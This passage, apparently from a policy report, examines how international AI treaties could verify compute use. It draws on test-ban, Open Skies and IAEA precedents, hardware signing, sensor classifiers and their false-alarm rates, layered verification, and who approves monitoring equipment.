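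The suppliers would have to be independent of each other, which is difficult for advanced chips. Three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated their manufacture in 2023. Older processes offer a wider choice of manufacturers, including some in China. Comparing outputs would also not detect a module that computed the right hash but leaked secrets by another route, so the host would still need its own copy of everything the module sent out.

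Signing data would need the least adaptation, because a module can keep its private key inside, as a CTBT station's token does. But whoever provides the key could keep a copy. Simmons described this problem for seismic stations, and it would also arise if an American manufacturer fused the key into a chip for a Chinese data centre. His remedy, having a unit from each side sign the data, would work here too.

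Signatures would not expose false data from AI chips either. The test-ban network can check a station's data against recordings from neighbouring countries, but verifiers of AI chips would have to rerun a sample of the declared work.

### A computation leaves few outside traces

Cross-checking works for earth tremors because the tremors reach stations the host does not control. Heat and electricity use may be the only outside traces of a computation, and even these can be modest. Training BLOOM, a large language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation.

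Sensors inside the data centre can reveal more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers that use power, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise it. Even without disguise, a 5 per cent error rate matters when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are secret training runs and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions:

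correct alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

About five out of six alarms would be false.

These sensors would all be in the host's building, so the host could easily reach a second power meter, whereas a seismic station in another country is hard to reach. A host can also spread its work across sites to leave a smaller trace at each one. Start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one such project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models, but Harack and colleagues assume that it will, so their rules would have to cover small data centres too.

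Cross-checking would therefore have to use different kinds of evidence instead of many sensors of one kind. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, provides a precedent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's declarations with findings from IAEA inspectors and with outside information.

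Three independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation, would together have an 87.5 per cent chance of revealing it. But layers are not always independent. A data centre missing from the host's declaration would escape the chip features, the network taps and the power meters at once, because nobody would have checked or installed them there. The other states would have to rely on people, satellites and records of chip sales to find it.

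### Who sees the results and who approves the equipment

Open Skies members can request any flight's photographs, and all CTBT members can obtain the monitoring network's raw recordings. Hosts accept this because the images have limited resolution and ground vibrations reveal few secrets. The raw data from an AI data centre would include the model and customers' conversations, which no host would share with dozens of governments. The United States has already rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for commercial secrets, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

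All members could still receive the signed hashes, which reveal almost nothing, and the results of each rerun. They could confirm that nobody had altered a record after its hash was sent, but they could not repeat the analysis themselves the way a national data centre can with seismic recordings. Because members would depend on whoever ran the test, an AI treaty's staff would have to report whether the rerun matched the declared work. That is closer to a judgement on compliance than anything the CTBT's Secretariat may issue, so governments would care a great deal about who those staff were.

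Consensus made Open Skies equipment acceptable because no state had to allow overflights with a camera its own experts had rejected. The same reason applies to a module inside a state's data centres. But requiring consensus was tolerable partly because sensors changed slowly and blocking a camera did little damage, whereas blocking a module update could shut down data centres. Wasil and colleagues mention a milder example from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls and decides by consensus. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists.

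A sensible compromise would require unanimity for the original design and for any new ability to collect data or switch off chips. A security fix could take effect after a short review unless a member objected on technical grounds, and a smaller technical panel could settle any dispute over the objection. In a treaty between only the United States and China, each would have a veto whatever the rules, so keeping modules working during a disagreement would be even more important.

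### Where the studies disagree

In an Uppsala University study, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

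From this they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, that monitors continuously and follows up anomalies with on-site inspections. But the figures show what governments agreed to, not how well it worked, and Open Skies is a multilateral treaty in which states inspect each other. If the first AI agreement is between Washington and Beijing, the same figures suggest that the two governments will want to do the inspections themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects bilateral arrangements to come first, as they did in nuclear arms control.

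Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. States tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector, and with an automatic trigger no state would have to make the accusation. This is a good idea if the alarms are reliable. With the error rates in the example above, inspectors would spend most of their time on compliant data centres, and governments would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

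They identify two practical difficulties that have little to do with hardware: pay and the pace of change. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The procedures for chemical weapons have needed little change since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

Proposals for AI treaties still rely heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chips, and the same four also include mechanisms beside the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities and leave remote hardware controls for later. Gathering the chips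 would make sampling and visits much easier, but it would place a considerable burden on everyone who uses them.

The studies differ more over whether verification is achievable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, contrasts authors who doubt that AI verification could be as robust as nuclear verification with Baker, who thinks that preparation could reduce the difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. He points out that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures. Undetected violations, however, would not appear in that record. He also acknowledges that an earlier IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, which is the failure most similar to missing hidden data centres.

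Some of the disagreement arises because the sources consider different obstacles, so their conclusions can both be right. Krawec rates inventories of data-centre hardware low on feasibility because no international body exists to demand them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a chip registry as achievable in the near term because the engineering is simple.

Similarly, estimates of how long verification would take to build differ because they assume different hardware. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using hardware separate from the AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates six to eight years or more for the most important mechanisms, which would be built into new chips.
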